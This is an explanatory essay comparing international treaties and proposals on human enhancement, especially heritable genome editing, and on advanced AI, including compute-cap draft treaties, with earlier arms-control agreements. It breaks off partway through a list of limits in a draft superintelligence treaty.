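# International agreements on human enhancement and advanced AI, compared with treaties on other dual-use technologies

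## Dual-use technologies and the forms an international rule can take

International agreements on dangerous technologies are promises between states to give up some use of a technology or to keep it within limits. Until 1945 such promises mostly concerned conduct in war. The Geneva Protocol of 1925, for example, outlawed the use of poison gas in battle but left states free to make and store it. According to *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* (2022), since the atomic bomb states have also tried to control the spread of technologies in peacetime. The Baruch Plan, an American proposal of 1946 to place atomic energy under international control, failed. Test bans, the non-proliferation regime and the conventions against biological and chemical weapons came later. Scientists, governments, companies and campaigners now ask for binding rules on human enhancement, which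 could change human nature, and on advanced AI, which could take over much of what people do.

### The technologies

A dual-use technology has peaceful uses but can also do serious harm. The centrifuges that enrich uranium for power stations can enrich it for a bomb if they run for longer. Chlorine disinfects drinking water, but the German army released it as a weapon at Ypres in 1915. Recombinant DNA methods are used to make insulin for diabetics, and the political scientist Francis Fukuyama warned in *Gene Regime* (2002) that they could also make disease agents resistant to antibiotics and vaccines.

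Officials often define "dual-use" more narrowly. CFG's *Double-edged tech*, a 2024 briefing from a European think tank, takes its definition from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that coordinate their export controls. Under that definition, dual-use items are those that serve both civilian and military purposes, including software. American rules on pathogen research are broader and cover work that might affect public health, crops, animals or the environment. Heritable genome editing has no obvious military use, so only the broader definition covers it, and any comparison with arms treaties is loose to that extent.

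Human enhancement means changing the body or mind to raise capacities beyond what treating illness requires. Its main kinds differ considerably in how far their effects extend.

- Drugs are the oldest kind. Athletes dope to build muscle or carry more oxygen, and students take Ritalin or Adderall to concentrate, with effects that The Hastings Center's *Enhancing Humans* describes as modest and short-lived.
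- Brain devices are electronics that surgeons implant so that paralysed people can control machines by thought. Healthy people might one day want them for memory or reasoning.
- Editing of body cells changes the DNA in some of a living person's tissue. The change ends with that person.
- Embryo selection alters no DNA. A clinic tests several embryos from in vitro fertilisation and the parents choose among them, at present mostly to avoid disease.
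- Heritable genome editing alters the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos to start a pregnancy, so that descendants can inherit the change.

The boundary between enhancement and medicine is not sharp, because what counts as normal is unclear. In a May 2002 talk on *Our Posthuman Future*, Fukuyama gave the example of Ritalin. He argued that attention deficit disorder is the far tail of an ordinary distribution of the ability to sit still in a classroom, so the same pill is treatment for some children and something else for many in the grey zone. Many psychiatrists would dispute his account of the disorder, but the grey zone exists. Sports bodies have had to draw such lines. At the 2008 Olympics, 23 of the 25 swimmers who broke world records wore the LZR Racer, a compressive full-body suit, which swimming's governing body then banned as an unfair advantage.

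Advanced AI means the most capable general AI systems of the day and their successors, up to superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental work. A general system is almost inherently dual-use, since one that finds software flaws for an engineer to repair can also find them for an intruder. Governments have not settled on the label. The American executive order of 2023, since revoked, used the term "dual-use" for some models, while the European Union's AI Act does not use it. Developers build these systems from data, algorithms and computing power, and CFG stresses that only computing power is a physical thing that inspectors could hope to trace.

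### Four legal forms

A treaty is a written agreement that is binding under international law on the states that consent to it. Many treaties are called conventions or protocols, but the name makes no legal difference. States sometimes begin with a loose framework convention and add more demanding duties later, as they did to protect the ozone layer with the Vienna Convention of 1985 and the Montreal Protocol of 1987.

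A declaration is a text that states adopt without becoming legally bound by it. In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, for example, 28 countries including the United States and China recognised risks from advanced AI. States can agree on declarations quickly, and a government that ignores one faces at most political consequences. Legal force alone is a poor basis for ranking instruments, though. Fukuyama's *Gene Regime* compares two texts on medical experiments. The Nuremberg Code, which came out of the trials of Nazi doctors, required the subject's consent, but many doctors elsewhere thought it too restrictive and it changed little in practice. The World Medical Association, a body of doctors rather than states, adopted the Helsinki Declaration in 1964. The profession accepted it more readily because it was self-regulation, though practice still varied widely from country to country.

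A moratorium is an agreed halt, for a set time or until stated conditions are met. It can be part of a treaty or rest only on parallel announcements. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped nuclear testing through parallel announcements in late 1958, and the halt lasted until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961.

In an export-control group, supplier states agree on a list of sensitive goods, and each member licenses their export under its own law. The Wassenaar Arrangement, the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Australia Group (for chemical and biological materials) work this way. These groups are useful because they restrict buyers that never agreed to the rules, but they have long been criticized for the same reason. They also suit physical goods better than code. The Wassenaar lists, for example, exempt software that is generally available to the public. The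 United States acted alone, not through such a group, when it began restricting sales of AI chips to China in October 2022. Japan and the Netherlands added their own restrictions the next year.

### How a treaty comes to bind

The Chemical Weapons Convention shows how a treaty comes to bind states. Diplomats negotiated the text in Geneva and finished it in 1992. It opened for signature in Paris in January 1993, and 130 states signed within days. Signing obliged them only to refrain from acts that would defeat the convention's purpose. A state formally commits itself to a treaty's duties by ratifying it, usually after its legislature has approved. In the United States, that approval takes two thirds of the senators voting. The convention required 65 ratifications and entered into force 180 days after the 65th, on 29 April 1997. From that day it bound only its parties, the states that had ratified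 it.

Treaties place duties on states, but companies and their staff make most chemicals. The Chemical Weapons Convention therefore requires each party to make the forbidden acts crimes under its own law, as Britain did with its Chemical Weapons Act of 1996. Some constitutions give a ratified treaty direct effect in the courts, but under others, including Britain's, a treaty does not change private people's rights or duties until parliament legislates.

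A treaty can stall at signature, ratification or entry into force. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 cannot enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it. Its drafters wanted every state with nuclear reactors to join before the ban took effect, but this requirement lets any one of the 44 block it. The US Senate voted the treaty down in 1999, India has never signed it, and it is still not in force.

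Such an agreement can have five parts. Scope is what the agreement forbids or limits. Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether parties comply. Incentives are what a state gains by joining, such as the access to peaceful nuclear technology that the Non-Proliferation Treaty offers states without nuclear weapons. Enforcement is the response to a breach, from public criticism to trade penalties. Exit covers the terms of leaving, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice and a statement of reasons. Not every agreement has all five parts. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, for example, has no inspectorate to verify compliance.

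### Early calls to govern the two together

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems and its chief scientist at the time, made the best-known early case for treating these technologies as one problem. In his Wired essay *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) called for "relinquishment" of the most dangerous work in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, meaning that people should give up pursuing certain kinds of knowledge. He judged that defensive shields would be about as dangerous as what they guarded against.

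He grouped the fields for three reasons. Engineered organisms, tiny machines and robots could all copy themselves, so one mistake might multiply, whereas a bomb goes off only once. None of them would need rare materials or large plants, so small groups could develop them. And all three risked an arms race driven more by commerce and curiosity than by war. As precedents, he cited the United States' unilateral decision to abandon biological weapons and the biological and chemical weapons conventions. He thought verification would be difficult but feasible, and would require inspections online and at physical sites, new protection for trade secrets, and scientists willing to blow the whistle. He also recognised that verification gets harder the more forbidden work resembles legitimate work, and that these fields do not divide neatly into civil and military uses.

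Joy's arguments hold up better in some cases than in others. His point about self-replication applies well to engineered microbes but hardly at all to edited children, since an inherited change spreads one generation at a time. His claim about materials holds for heritable editing, which needs a fertility clinic and skilled staff. It has so far been wrong for advanced AI, because training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips in large data centres. His worry still applies to finished models, though, because anyone who holds the file can copy it. His reliance on the biological convention as a source of experience with verification looks weakest, since negotiations to give it an inspection system collapsed the year after he wrote.

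The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose forecasts had prompted Joy to write, replied within months. Kurzweil (2000) argued that the developments were inevitable and that the proper response was ethical guidelines and responsible oversight.

Fukuyama also rejected that fatalism, but he did not accept Joy's grouping. In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), he replied to Joy that machines that might kill their makers are "the easiest to deal with", because the danger is obvious and people protect themselves. He thought information technology did little harm and had rightly been subject to little regulation. Biotechnology worried him more because its benefits and harms come together. His deepest objection was political. He argued that equal rights rest on the observed fact that human beings are much alike, and that parents who could buy genetic advantages for their children would in time make that fact untrue.

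Fukuyama wanted regulation that would steer biotechnology towards therapy and away from redesign, with an outright ban on reproductive cloning. He thought countries should first build national bodies able to tell good uses from bad, and then harmonise their rules, since there must be "something to harmonize". He answered the objection that research would move abroad by saying that murders do not discredit the law against murder. This shows that a rule may be worth having even if some evade it, but not that a state will keep the rule while its competitors profit from the research it forbids, and Fukuyama himself expected some Asian governments to stay out. In *Gene Regime* he conceded that formal, top-down international regulation had a poor record. *Toward a More Communitarian Future*, a review in the Michigan Law Review, found his fears compelling but his regulatory framework much less so.

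Fukuyama's light treatment of computing reflects the internet of the 1990s rather than anything like today's AI. But according to Ian McAuley's *Public ideas*, which summarises a 2025 interview, Fukuyama still believes that the power to manipulate living things may matter more in the long run than AI.

The proposal closest to an actual treaty came from Grant Wilson and Seth Baum, who worked on global catastrophic risks. In *Minimizing global catastrophic and existential risks from emerging technologies through international law* (2013), Wilson argued that bioengineering, nanotechnology and AI fall between existing legal regimes, leaving countries largely free to develop them without safeguards. In *Seven Reasons For Integrated Emerging Technologies Governance* (2013), Baum called for a single regime for all emerging technologies. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, which he directs, lists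 among his reasons the dual-use problem, the need for forecasting, openness in laboratories and whistleblowing, all of which are administrative matters. Baum's claim that the same offices and skills would serve every field is more modest than Joy's and easier to defend.

*How to Create an International Treaty for Emerging Technologies* (Wilson and Baum, 2013) adds geoengineering to the list of technologies and reviews the bodies that could host a treaty. The UN General Assembly is the usual source of global treaties, but only states and certain UN bodies can put an item on its agenda. The World Health Organization had concluded only one treaty, on tobacco (it adopted a second, on pandemics, in 2025), and AI lies outside its remit. UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, prefers non-binding texts. The OECD had only 34 members, all of them developed countries. Wilson and Baum leaned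 towards a new body that would study the technologies first and draft a treaty later. They used "bioengineering" to mean the engineering of microbes and viruses, and did not consider human enhancement.

They acknowledged obstacles, including "treaty fatigue" in governments that lack the money or the will to administer more agreements. Their own fundraising campaign suggests that interest was low at the time. According to Baum's account in *New IEET Article On International Treaties For Emerging Technologies*, they had hoped to raise $8,000 for a full journal article but raised $300. Marchant and Allenby (2017) later went further, arguing that formal treaties take too many resources to work for most technologies and that informal instruments are more promising.

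Of those calling for international rules on both AI and bioengineering, the historian Yuval Noah Harari has reached the largest audience. Euronews (2019) reported him describing the two together as a threat that states can meet only at the global level. At Davos in January 2020, he told political and business leaders that "no nation can regulate AI and bioengineering by itself" (Harari, 2020, *Read Yuval Harari's blistering warning to Davos in full*). He gave two reasons for treating them together. The first is that both invite an arms race, in which every government will say it does not want to build killer robots or engineer babies, but must do it first because it cannot trust its rivals. The second is that the technologies can be combined. A government or company with biological knowledge, computing power and data would be able to predict and manipulate people, and armies and corporations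 might then breed or engineer people to be more intelligent and disciplined but less compassionate.

Harari asked for "some global rules" without specifying their content. His model was the football World Cup, where rival nations accept common rules. The analogy is weak because teams need shared rules to play at all, and fouls happen in front of a referee and a crowd. A state that secretly broke a ban on a military or commercial technology might gain by it and might not be caught. Harari's own account of the arms race describes this problem, which the World Cup model does not solve. When he returned to Davos in January 2026, he spoke mainly about AI, which he described as an agent and no longer a mere tool, according to Boston Global Forum's *Yuval Noah Harari at WEF Davos 2026* (2026). The more detailed proposals for rules have likewise mostly addressed one technology at a time.

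## Proposals for international rules on human enhancement

### The law in force

The Council of Europe's *Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine* (1997), usually called the Oviedo Convention, has forbidden heritable genome editing since it came into force in December 1999. The Council is a human-rights organisation of 46 states and is separate from the European Union.

Article 13 of the Oviedo Convention allows interventions that seek to modify the human genome only for preventive, diagnostic or therapeutic purposes, and only if they do not aim to change the genome of any descendants. The first condition rules out genetic enhancement, even in one adult's body cells. The second rules out heritable editing, even to prevent a fatal disease. A cancer treatment that damages a patient's sperm as a side effect does not breach the article, because the damage is not its aim. Article 14 forbids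 parents to choose a child's sex through assisted reproduction, except to avoid a serious hereditary disease linked to sex. The convention has no specific rule on drugs or brain implants for healthy people.

A January 1998 protocol adds a ban on creating a human being genetically identical to another, living or dead. It leaves the definition of "human being" to national law. When the Netherlands signed, it declared that it interpreted the term as covering only someone who has been born. Under that interpretation, the protocol forbids the birth of a cloned child but does not cover cloned embryos in a laboratory.

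The Council of Europe's *Chart of signatures and ratifications* (2025) listed 31 ratifications of the convention and 24 of the protocol in November 2025, all by Council members. Germany, Britain and Russia have not signed either text. Italy, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden signed both in the 1990s but have ratified neither, while France ratified the convention in 2011 but not the protocol. The United States, Japan, Canada and Australia are eligible to sign but have not. China and India are not parties either.

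Some countries stayed out of the convention for reasons other than disagreement with Article 13. Germany objected mainly that the convention was too lax about research on people who cannot consent, and Britain that it was too strict in forbidding the creation of embryos for research. Both ban heritable editing by national statute, as *European Convention Continues to Ban Germline Editing* notes. It was published by the Center for Genetics and Society, which campaigns against the practice. Since 2015, the US Congress has used the annual budget to stop the drug regulator from considering applications for heritable editing. Hunt's *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies*, a CNN report of July 2026, put the number of countries that prohibit it by law at 70. The treaty therefore adds less prohibition than its text suggests, but it makes a ban somewhat harder to undo. A parliament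 can repeal its own ban alone, while a party to the convention would have to get the treaty amended or leave it.

The Council of Europe has considered amending Article 13 once. Its bioethics committee began re-examining the article in November 2020 and, according to the Center for Genetics and Society, concluded in June 2021 that the conditions for changing it were not met. The committee chose instead to clarify the text, and the clarifications confirm that the article applies to any intervention seeking to modify the human genome. The treaty's explanatory report had already allowed laboratory work on sperm and eggs that will not be used for procreation, provided an ethics body approves.

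### A draft treaty to preserve the species

The fullest proposal for a worldwide ban came out of a conference at Boston University in September 2001. Annas, Andrews and Isasi (2002), in *Protecting the Endangered Human*, published the text as a "Convention on the Preservation of the Human Species". The three were health lawyers, and they offered it as a basis for negotiation. It has six articles:

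- Article 1 obliges parties to take all reasonable action, including criminal laws, to stop anyone from starting or trying to start a pregnancy with embryos or reproductive cells that have undergone intentional inheritable modification. It also covers "other form of gestation", which would take in an artificial womb.
- Article 2 imposes the same duty for pregnancies begun by cloning.
- Article 3 requires each party to regulate fertility clinics and embryo laboratories for consent, safety and ethics.
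- Article 4 creates a conference of the parties and a secretariat to oversee the convention.
- Article 5 forbids reservations, the statements by which a state exempts itself from part of a treaty when it joins.
- Article 6 defines the technical terms. "Embryo" begins with the fertilised egg, and "reproductive cell" includes the precursors of sperm and eggs.

Articles 1 and 2 of the 2002 draft forbid starting a pregnancy with an edited or cloned embryo. Laboratories could still edit embryos for study under national rules, so governments that disagree about embryo research could sign the same text. Like the Oviedo Convention, the draft makes no exception for preventing disease, but it is stricter about reservations. Armenia joined the Oviedo Convention in 2025 with a reservation to Article 14, because Armenian law lets a family with three children of one sex choose the sex of the next. Under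 the 2002 draft, a state whose law conflicted with the rules on editing or cloning would have to change that law or stay out of the treaty.

The draft sets out only its scope in detail. It has no terms for entry into force or withdrawal and offers countries nothing in return for joining. Annas and colleagues called monitoring and enforcement perhaps the most difficult challenge and left the details for later. They wanted a broadly representative body that would publicly name violators. They also wanted two new international crimes, one for starting a pregnancy to create a clone and one for starting a pregnancy with a genetically altered embryo. They wanted the International Criminal Court to try such cases but doubted that it could do so soon. An earlier version came with a list of further matters for national law, including licences for fertility clinics, five years of follow-up on children's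 health and an end to patents on human genes.

Their argument starts from human rights. On this view, people have equal rights because they belong to one species, and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the concept of crimes against humanity both depend on that shared membership. Altering the species would therefore tamper with the foundation of rights. They argued that no scientist or company is entitled to do that on behalf of everyone else, and that only a body representing everyone could decide, which they took to mean the United Nations. They also borrowed the precautionary principle from environmental law, under which anyone proposing a hazardous activity must show that it is likely to do more good than harm. A ban places that burden on those who want to go ahead, because they must first persuade legislators to change the law. They argued that the ban has to be international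 because researchers can move to another country.

Finally, they expected successful editing to produce a new species or subspecies that would regard ordinary people as fit for slavery or slaughter, and thought ordinary people might attack first. They therefore described species-altering experiments as potential weapons of mass destruction.

This prediction is hard to defend. A child with one altered letter of DNA does not belong to another species, and a separate species would form only if populations stopped having children together for a very long time. Fukuyama's worry about purchased advantages depends only on inequality, which is much more likely. The arguments about the burden of proof and safety do not depend on the prediction, and Annas and colleagues thought the safety argument alone justified a treaty.

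### Halts and recommendations

The birth of gene-edited twins in China, which the scientist He Jiankui announced in November 2018, turned attention from permanent bans to temporary ones. In March 2019 Eric Lander and 17 other scientists and ethicists, from seven countries, published *Adopt a moratorium on heritable genome editing* in Nature. Two of them, Emmanuelle Charpentier and Feng Zhang, had helped develop CRISPR, the standard editing method. The group proposed that governments announce a fixed period, perhaps five years, in which nobody would start a pregnancy with edited sperm, eggs or embryos. Laboratory research and the editing of body cells in patients could continue.

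After the fixed period, each state would decide for itself whether to allow a particular use. It would first give public notice that it was considering the use and consult other countries for a further period, perhaps two years. It would then assess openly whether the use was justified on technical, medical and ethical grounds, and establish that its own society broadly agreed. Two countries could follow all these steps and reach opposite decisions. Lander's group chose voluntary pledges over a treaty, which they thought would be too rigid. Their plan requires much less of governments than the 2002 draft does, so more governments could accept it. However, a single permissive state could lawfully open its clinics to patients from the rest of the world once it had given notice and consulted other countries.

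No group of states adopted the plan. The World Health Organization had meanwhile appointed an expert committee, which reported in July 2021 and did not propose a treaty either. *Navigating the human gene editing scene and proposing a new governance framework* lists the committee's recommendations: leadership by the WHO, international collaboration on oversight, registries of clinical trials, a confidential channel for reporting malpractice, fair access to treatments, public education and a set of ethical principles. Most of these apply as much to editing patients' body cells as to editing embryos. The registry exists, and since 2021 it has added 48 trials whose entries mention gene editing. The committee also asked for a review of its recommendations within three years, but no review had appeared by the end of 2025.

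Such texts, like declarations, are what lawyers call soft law. *Technology-responsive regulation for genome editing* lists speed and tolerance of scientific uncertainty among soft law's advantages. But soft law works only to the extent that national authorities adopt it, and the missing review suggests that they and the WHO can easily neglect it.

In May 2025 the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy, the American Society of Gene & Cell Therapy and the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine called for a longer halt, a ten-year international moratorium on heritable editing. They repeated the call in November 2025, after start-ups had announced plans to edit embryos. The alliance represents firms as well as researchers. Its members develop treatments for living patients and would probably suffer from a scandal over children harmed by editing, so they have a commercial as well as an ethical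 reason to want the moratorium. The commercial reason does not make the request less sincere, and it gives the moratorium support from industry that most bans lack.

Temporary halts in this field tend to need renewing. In 1997, an American advisory commission recommended a five-year halt to human cloning, and Annas and colleagues noted in 2002 that this period would have expired by then. The five-year pause Lander proposed in 2019 would have ended in 2024. Each group expected the pause to lead to a decision about what should follow it, but no international decision was made in either case.

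UNESCO's Universal Declaration on the Human Genome and Human Rights (1997) rejected reproductive cloning as contrary to human dignity, but said only that heritable genetic changes could be contrary to it. In November 2025, UNESCO's member states adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, the main example of a non-binding text that covers more than genetics. It applies to devices that record or alter activity in the nervous system, from implants to consumer headbands. The recommendation calls on governments to protect mental privacy and freedom of thought and to require explicit consent for the use of brain data. It advises against non-therapeutic use in children and young people, whose brains are still developing, but does not ban adults from using devices to improve memory. It also warns against employers using such devices to monitor productivity.

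Member states are supposed to bring a UNESCO recommendation before their authorities and report on what they do. The attraction is that nearly every government belongs to UNESCO, including several that would never sign a treaty on enhancement. A non-binding recommendation also suits neurotechnology better than embryo editing, because an adult can usually stop using a headband and some implants can be removed, whereas an edited child has the change for life.

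### What the 2026 embryo studies found

Many of these calls for restraint were based on the danger of the method. Standard CRISPR uses a protein called Cas9 to cut both strands of DNA at a chosen place. Early human embryos repair such cuts badly, and in earlier experiments up to half of the cells ended up with damaged or missing chromosomes. Base editing instead nicks one strand and chemically converts a single DNA letter into another. In June 2026, two teams reported the effects of base editing in human embryos. The University of Cambridge study was published in Nature first, and the Columbia University study, initially posted as a preprint on 1 June, was published there by September.

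Jerabek, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient base editing and development in human embryos without chromosomal alterations*, compared the two methods at the same places in the genome. The Columbia team targeted PCSK9, a gene that raises cholesterol, and the HBG gene pair, where changing one DNA letter keeps the fetal form of haemoglobin active and so eases sickle cell disease. They chose these genes because researchers had already studied them closely in body cells. The embryos did not carry a disease for the edits to correct.

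Cas9 did much more damage than base editing. In 23 cells from embryos that received Cas9, the team counted 119 chromosome breaks, about a fifth of them at the two target sites. The two chromosomes that carry the targets were intact in all 117 cells from base-edited embryos. The team also tested for missing DNA around the targets. In the Cas9 samples, they found deletions of 740 and 1,116 letters, and in 17 of 48 attempts they recovered no DNA from the region. Every base-edited sample gave a fragment of normal length. The Cas9 cells came from only seven embryos, so the exact rates are uncertain. Both tests may also have missed mid-sized deletions on one of a cell's two copies of the region.

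Editing was efficient but uneven. When the team injected the editor as a protein and targeted only PCSK9, 61 per cent of 77 cells had the edit in both copies of the gene, 23 per cent in one copy and 16 per cent in neither. The form of delivery greatly affected how the embryos developed. None of the 19 embryos that received the editor as RNA, the molecule from which a cell makes the protein, got beyond the first few divisions. Eight of the 25 that received the protein after fertilisation reached the later stages, and the researchers grew stem-cell lines from three edited embryos.

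Two problems remained. The first was mosaicism, in which an embryo's cells differ from one another. It appeared in seven of the nine embryos where the team could compare several cells. A fertilised egg has usually copied its DNA before editing begins, so the editor has to change four copies of each target instead of two. Mosaicism also makes embryo testing less reliable, because clinics test a few cells from the outer layer, which becomes the placenta, and those cells may not match the ones that become the child. The second problem was editing in the wrong place. The guide molecule that directs the editor to HBG also directed it to 11 of 14 suspected sites elsewhere, and at the worst of them about 37 per cent of the DNA read carried a change. The PCSK9 guide led to editing at one unintended site, where under 1 per cent of the DNA read carried a change.

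In *Base editing reveals an essential role for NANOG in human embryogenesis*, the Cambridge team (Bower, Orsi and colleagues, 2026) disabled a gene called NANOG to learn what it does. They injected the editor together with the sperm. Of 28 embryos, 12 began to form blastocysts, the hollow balls of cells that embryos become after five or six days, a rate near that usually seen in fertility clinics. The edited embryos failed to form the cells from which the body grows, although cells that lead to the placenta and yolk sac survived. NANOG is therefore essential to human development, and these embryos could never have become children.

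Bower and colleagues found the intended edit in 39 of 46 small samples from the blastocysts. In 17 of these it was in both copies of the gene, while the other 22 had it in one copy or were mosaic. They saw no loss of chromosome material in the 23 samples they checked. At ten sites where unintended edits were predicted, the rate of change was 0.15 per cent or less. Most blastocysts also had an unplanned change to a neighbouring DNA letter that does not affect the protein. According to the University of Cambridge's *Two human embryos, with and without the gene NANOG*, the embryos were surplus from fertility treatment, the British regulator had licensed the work, and no embryo grew for longer than six and a half days.

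The experiments weaken one reason for a ban without removing it. They show that serious chromosome damage comes from the double cut and not from editing as such, but they provide no evidence about pregnancy or a child's later health. Jerabek and colleagues called clinical use premature and added that neither of their edits would qualify under the American national academies' guidance, which would allow only variants already common in nature. Krishanu Saha, a biomedical engineer who was not involved, said he "would not call it a breakthrough", according to Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology's future uses*. Hunt reported that Amander Clark, a developmental biologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, had thought embryo editing a "non-starter" six years earlier but now considered therapeutic use possible in future.

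In October 2026, Ross and Dawson called for enforceable rules in a viewpoint in the medical journal JAMA. A criminal statute would meet that demand, as would a treaty that obliged its parties to pass one, but voluntary pledges of the kind Lander's group wanted would not. South Africa has reopened consultation on its position. Its 2024 national research-ethics guidelines set conditions for research on heritable editing, and critics read them as permission for something that no other country had openly allowed. The 2019 plan would have left such a choice to South Africa, after notice and discussion abroad.

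### The case against prohibition, and the replies

People who oppose heritable editing because it is unsafe ought to change their minds if it becomes safe, so a conditional moratorium fits their view. Those who think it is wrong to redesign descendants at all need a permanent ban like the one in the Oviedo Convention. Anyone arguing against prohibition has to answer both objections.

The case against banning embryo editing begins with reproductive liberty. The American lawyer John Robertson argued that decisions about having children are so central to people's lives that the state may interfere only to prevent substantial harm. He and the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin extended this argument to cloning, at least where it was the only way to have a genetically related child. Editing is easier to defend than cloning because an edited child still has two genetic parents and a new genome. Parents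 already choose schools, diets and vaccines for children who cannot consent, and they may already choose among embryos. On this view, the burden of proof falls on supporters of a ban, who must explain why changing an embryo is so different that criminal law should forbid it everywhere.

Annas and colleagues denied that there is a right to a genetically related child. They wrote that if the genetic tie were what mattered, an infertile man could satisfy his right by having his identical twin father a child with the infertile man's wife, since the tie would be the same, yet few would say that it did. They added that a woman must supply the eggs and carry the pregnancy, and that the child is the subject of the experiment. The twin example suggests that parenthood involves more than genes, but it hardly shows that a couple's wish for a healthy child of their own deserves no protection. The point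 about the child is stronger, because arguments from liberty have always made an exception for harm to others.

The other main argument against a ban is that some children would develop diseases that editing could have prevented. Embryo selection is enough for most couples who risk passing on a genetic illness, but it cannot help a few. If both parents have cystic fibrosis, or one parent has two copies of the gene for Huntington's disease, every embryo will inherit the disease. Other couples produce so few embryos that none are usable after testing. Jerabek and colleagues noted the low birth rates after testing and suggested that editing might increase the number of usable embryos. The number of affected parents may also grow, since gene therapy helps patients live longer but leaves the mutation in their eggs or sperm. Some philosophers go further and argue that parents who could safely prevent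 a grave illness would be wrong not to.

The argument broadens if editing can reduce common diseases. In a modelling study in Nature, Peter Visscher and colleagues (2025) estimated that changing a few variants in an embryo could sharply lower the lifetime risk of conditions such as heart disease. Almost anyone could then benefit, but the objections could apply just as widely, because lowering an ordinary person's risk below the normal level is at least close to enhancement.

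Critics answer that the need is small and that other remedies exist. Couples can use donated eggs or sperm, or adopt. The philosopher Tina Rulli argued in 2019 that editing an embryo to have a child does not cure anyone, since the parents create the patient by deciding to go ahead. In her view, the parents gain a genetic tie, which is worth something but does not compare with saving a life. Laurie Zoloth, a professor of religion and ethics at the University of Chicago, told Hunt that heart risk "could be addressed by lifestyle choices" and might well be treatable with medicines by the time such children grew up. She also thought nobody can test the method in pregnancy without "an actual pregnancy and a child".

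Defenders of editing can fairly reply that the first child conceived by in vitro fertilisation, born in 1978, was also an experiment. A rule against any risk to a future child would have forbidden a treatment that has since produced millions of healthy people. The comparison has limits, because in vitro fertilisation is not meant to alter DNA and a failed edit can pass to grandchildren. But it shows that requiring certainty before the first pregnancy is in effect a permanent ban.

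The two sides also disagree about inequality. Zoloth feared a future in which wealthy parents have "curated" children and the rest cannot compete. The biologist Lee Silver predicted a split between the "GenRich" and "the naturals", though he thought the market would make it unstoppable. Supporters of editing reply that public health systems could pay for it, and that a ban also favours the rich, who can travel to a clinic abroad. In 2002 Annas and colleagues dismissed equal access as "pie in the sky" while most of the world lacked modern medical care. Their objection applies to almost every new treatment, and states do not usually ban a medicine because it reaches the rich first. The objection is stronger against enhancement, because part of the benefit is being ahead of other people.

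Genetic changes that pass to descendants are the hardest issue, because Oviedo protects descendants from them whatever the benefit. Peter Sykora and Arthur Caplan, who had urged the Council of Europe in 2017 not to reaffirm its ban, argued in 2026 that if a later generation can undo an edit, parents no longer bind all their descendants for ever. That would remove one of the main reasons for treating heritable editing differently from other medicine. Base editing makes such reversal more plausible. The type used in both 2026 studies changes the DNA letter A to G, and another type can in principle change it back, whereas a stretch of DNA that Cas9 has deleted is hard to restore.

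Reversing an edit would still not help the person who carries it, because the reversal would be made in that person's embryos. Each descendant who wanted it would have to know about the first edit and would need fertility treatment and a second edit, with its own risk of mosaicism and unintended changes. Unnoticed errors from the first edit would still be inherited. Sykora and Caplan's argument is therefore a better reply to the claim that editing is irrevocable than to the claim that it is unsafe, and it depends on records and clinics lasting for generations.

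## Proposals for international rules on advanced AI

People who want international rules on advanced AI disagree about what the rules should limit. Some would cap the computing power that developers may use to train a model. Others would forbid particular results or behaviours, however a developer arrives at them. In 2026, heads of government and people inside AI companies called mainly for an international agency or a way to slow development down. None of these proposals is law yet. The Council of Europe's convention on AI deals with human rights and democracy and does not limit how capable a system may become. The Delhi Declaration of February 2026 is not binding.

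### Caps on computing power

Training an AI model takes an enormous number of calculations, which engineers count in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Models trained with more FLOP have generally been more capable, so capping FLOP is a rough way to limit a model's capability before the model exists.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti 2023), written with Akash Wasil, presents an early complete draft treaty. Its parties would prohibit the development, possession and use of AI systems trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, including military systems. Read literally, the ban would have required the parties to switch off GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 and which later estimates suggest took more than ten times the permitted computing power to train. Developers of systems above 10²¹ FLOP would have to show that they followed safeguards such as outside audits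 and information security. The parties would also ban human-level AI, however much computing power it needed.

The monitoring duties are weaker. Parties would report their large stocks of chips, rehearse stopping a training run in an emergency, protect whistleblowers, share a hotline and meet every year to review the thresholds. But they would only promise to negotiate in good faith on an inspection protocol and an enforcement agency, so a state could comply fully with the treaty for years before anyone had the power to check its data centres.

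The AI Treaty open letter, which appeared shortly before Britain's AI summit of November 2023, called for compute thresholds that fall over time, a joint safety laboratory modelled on the particle-physics centre CERN, shared access to models within safe limits, and a commission to monitor compliance. It gave no figures for the thresholds. ContentEngine's *Top AI and Policy Experts Call for an International AI Safety Treaty* lists Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who helped found modern AI, among the signatories. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), which reviewed the proposals made since 2023, offered a milder treaty. Crossing its threshold would lead to audits and possibly an order to pause, but a model would not be illegal for its size alone.

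The most detailed draft is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the book, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argue that superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone. The drafters say that they are not well versed in international law and that their numbers are best guesses.

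Article I forbids the parties to develop superintelligence or to let anyone under their jurisdiction do so. Article II defines it as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test for that, so the draft relies on a presumption. Development that breaks the training limits without permission counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, even if the developer only wanted a better video generator. Articles IV and V contain the limits:

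- Parties ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP.
- They ban post-training above 10²³ FLOP. Post-training is the further training that developers give a model after its first, general training. The draft also counts as post-training any new training of a model that is older than the treaty.
- They report any run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP to a new International Superintelligence Agency before it starts, and hand over the code. If the agency has not answered within 30 days the run may go ahead, but the agency can give itself more time, and it can order a pause later.
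- Runs below 10²² FLOP need no approval.
- Any cluster of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s must be in a facility that the agency monitors. The H100 is an AI chip made by Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

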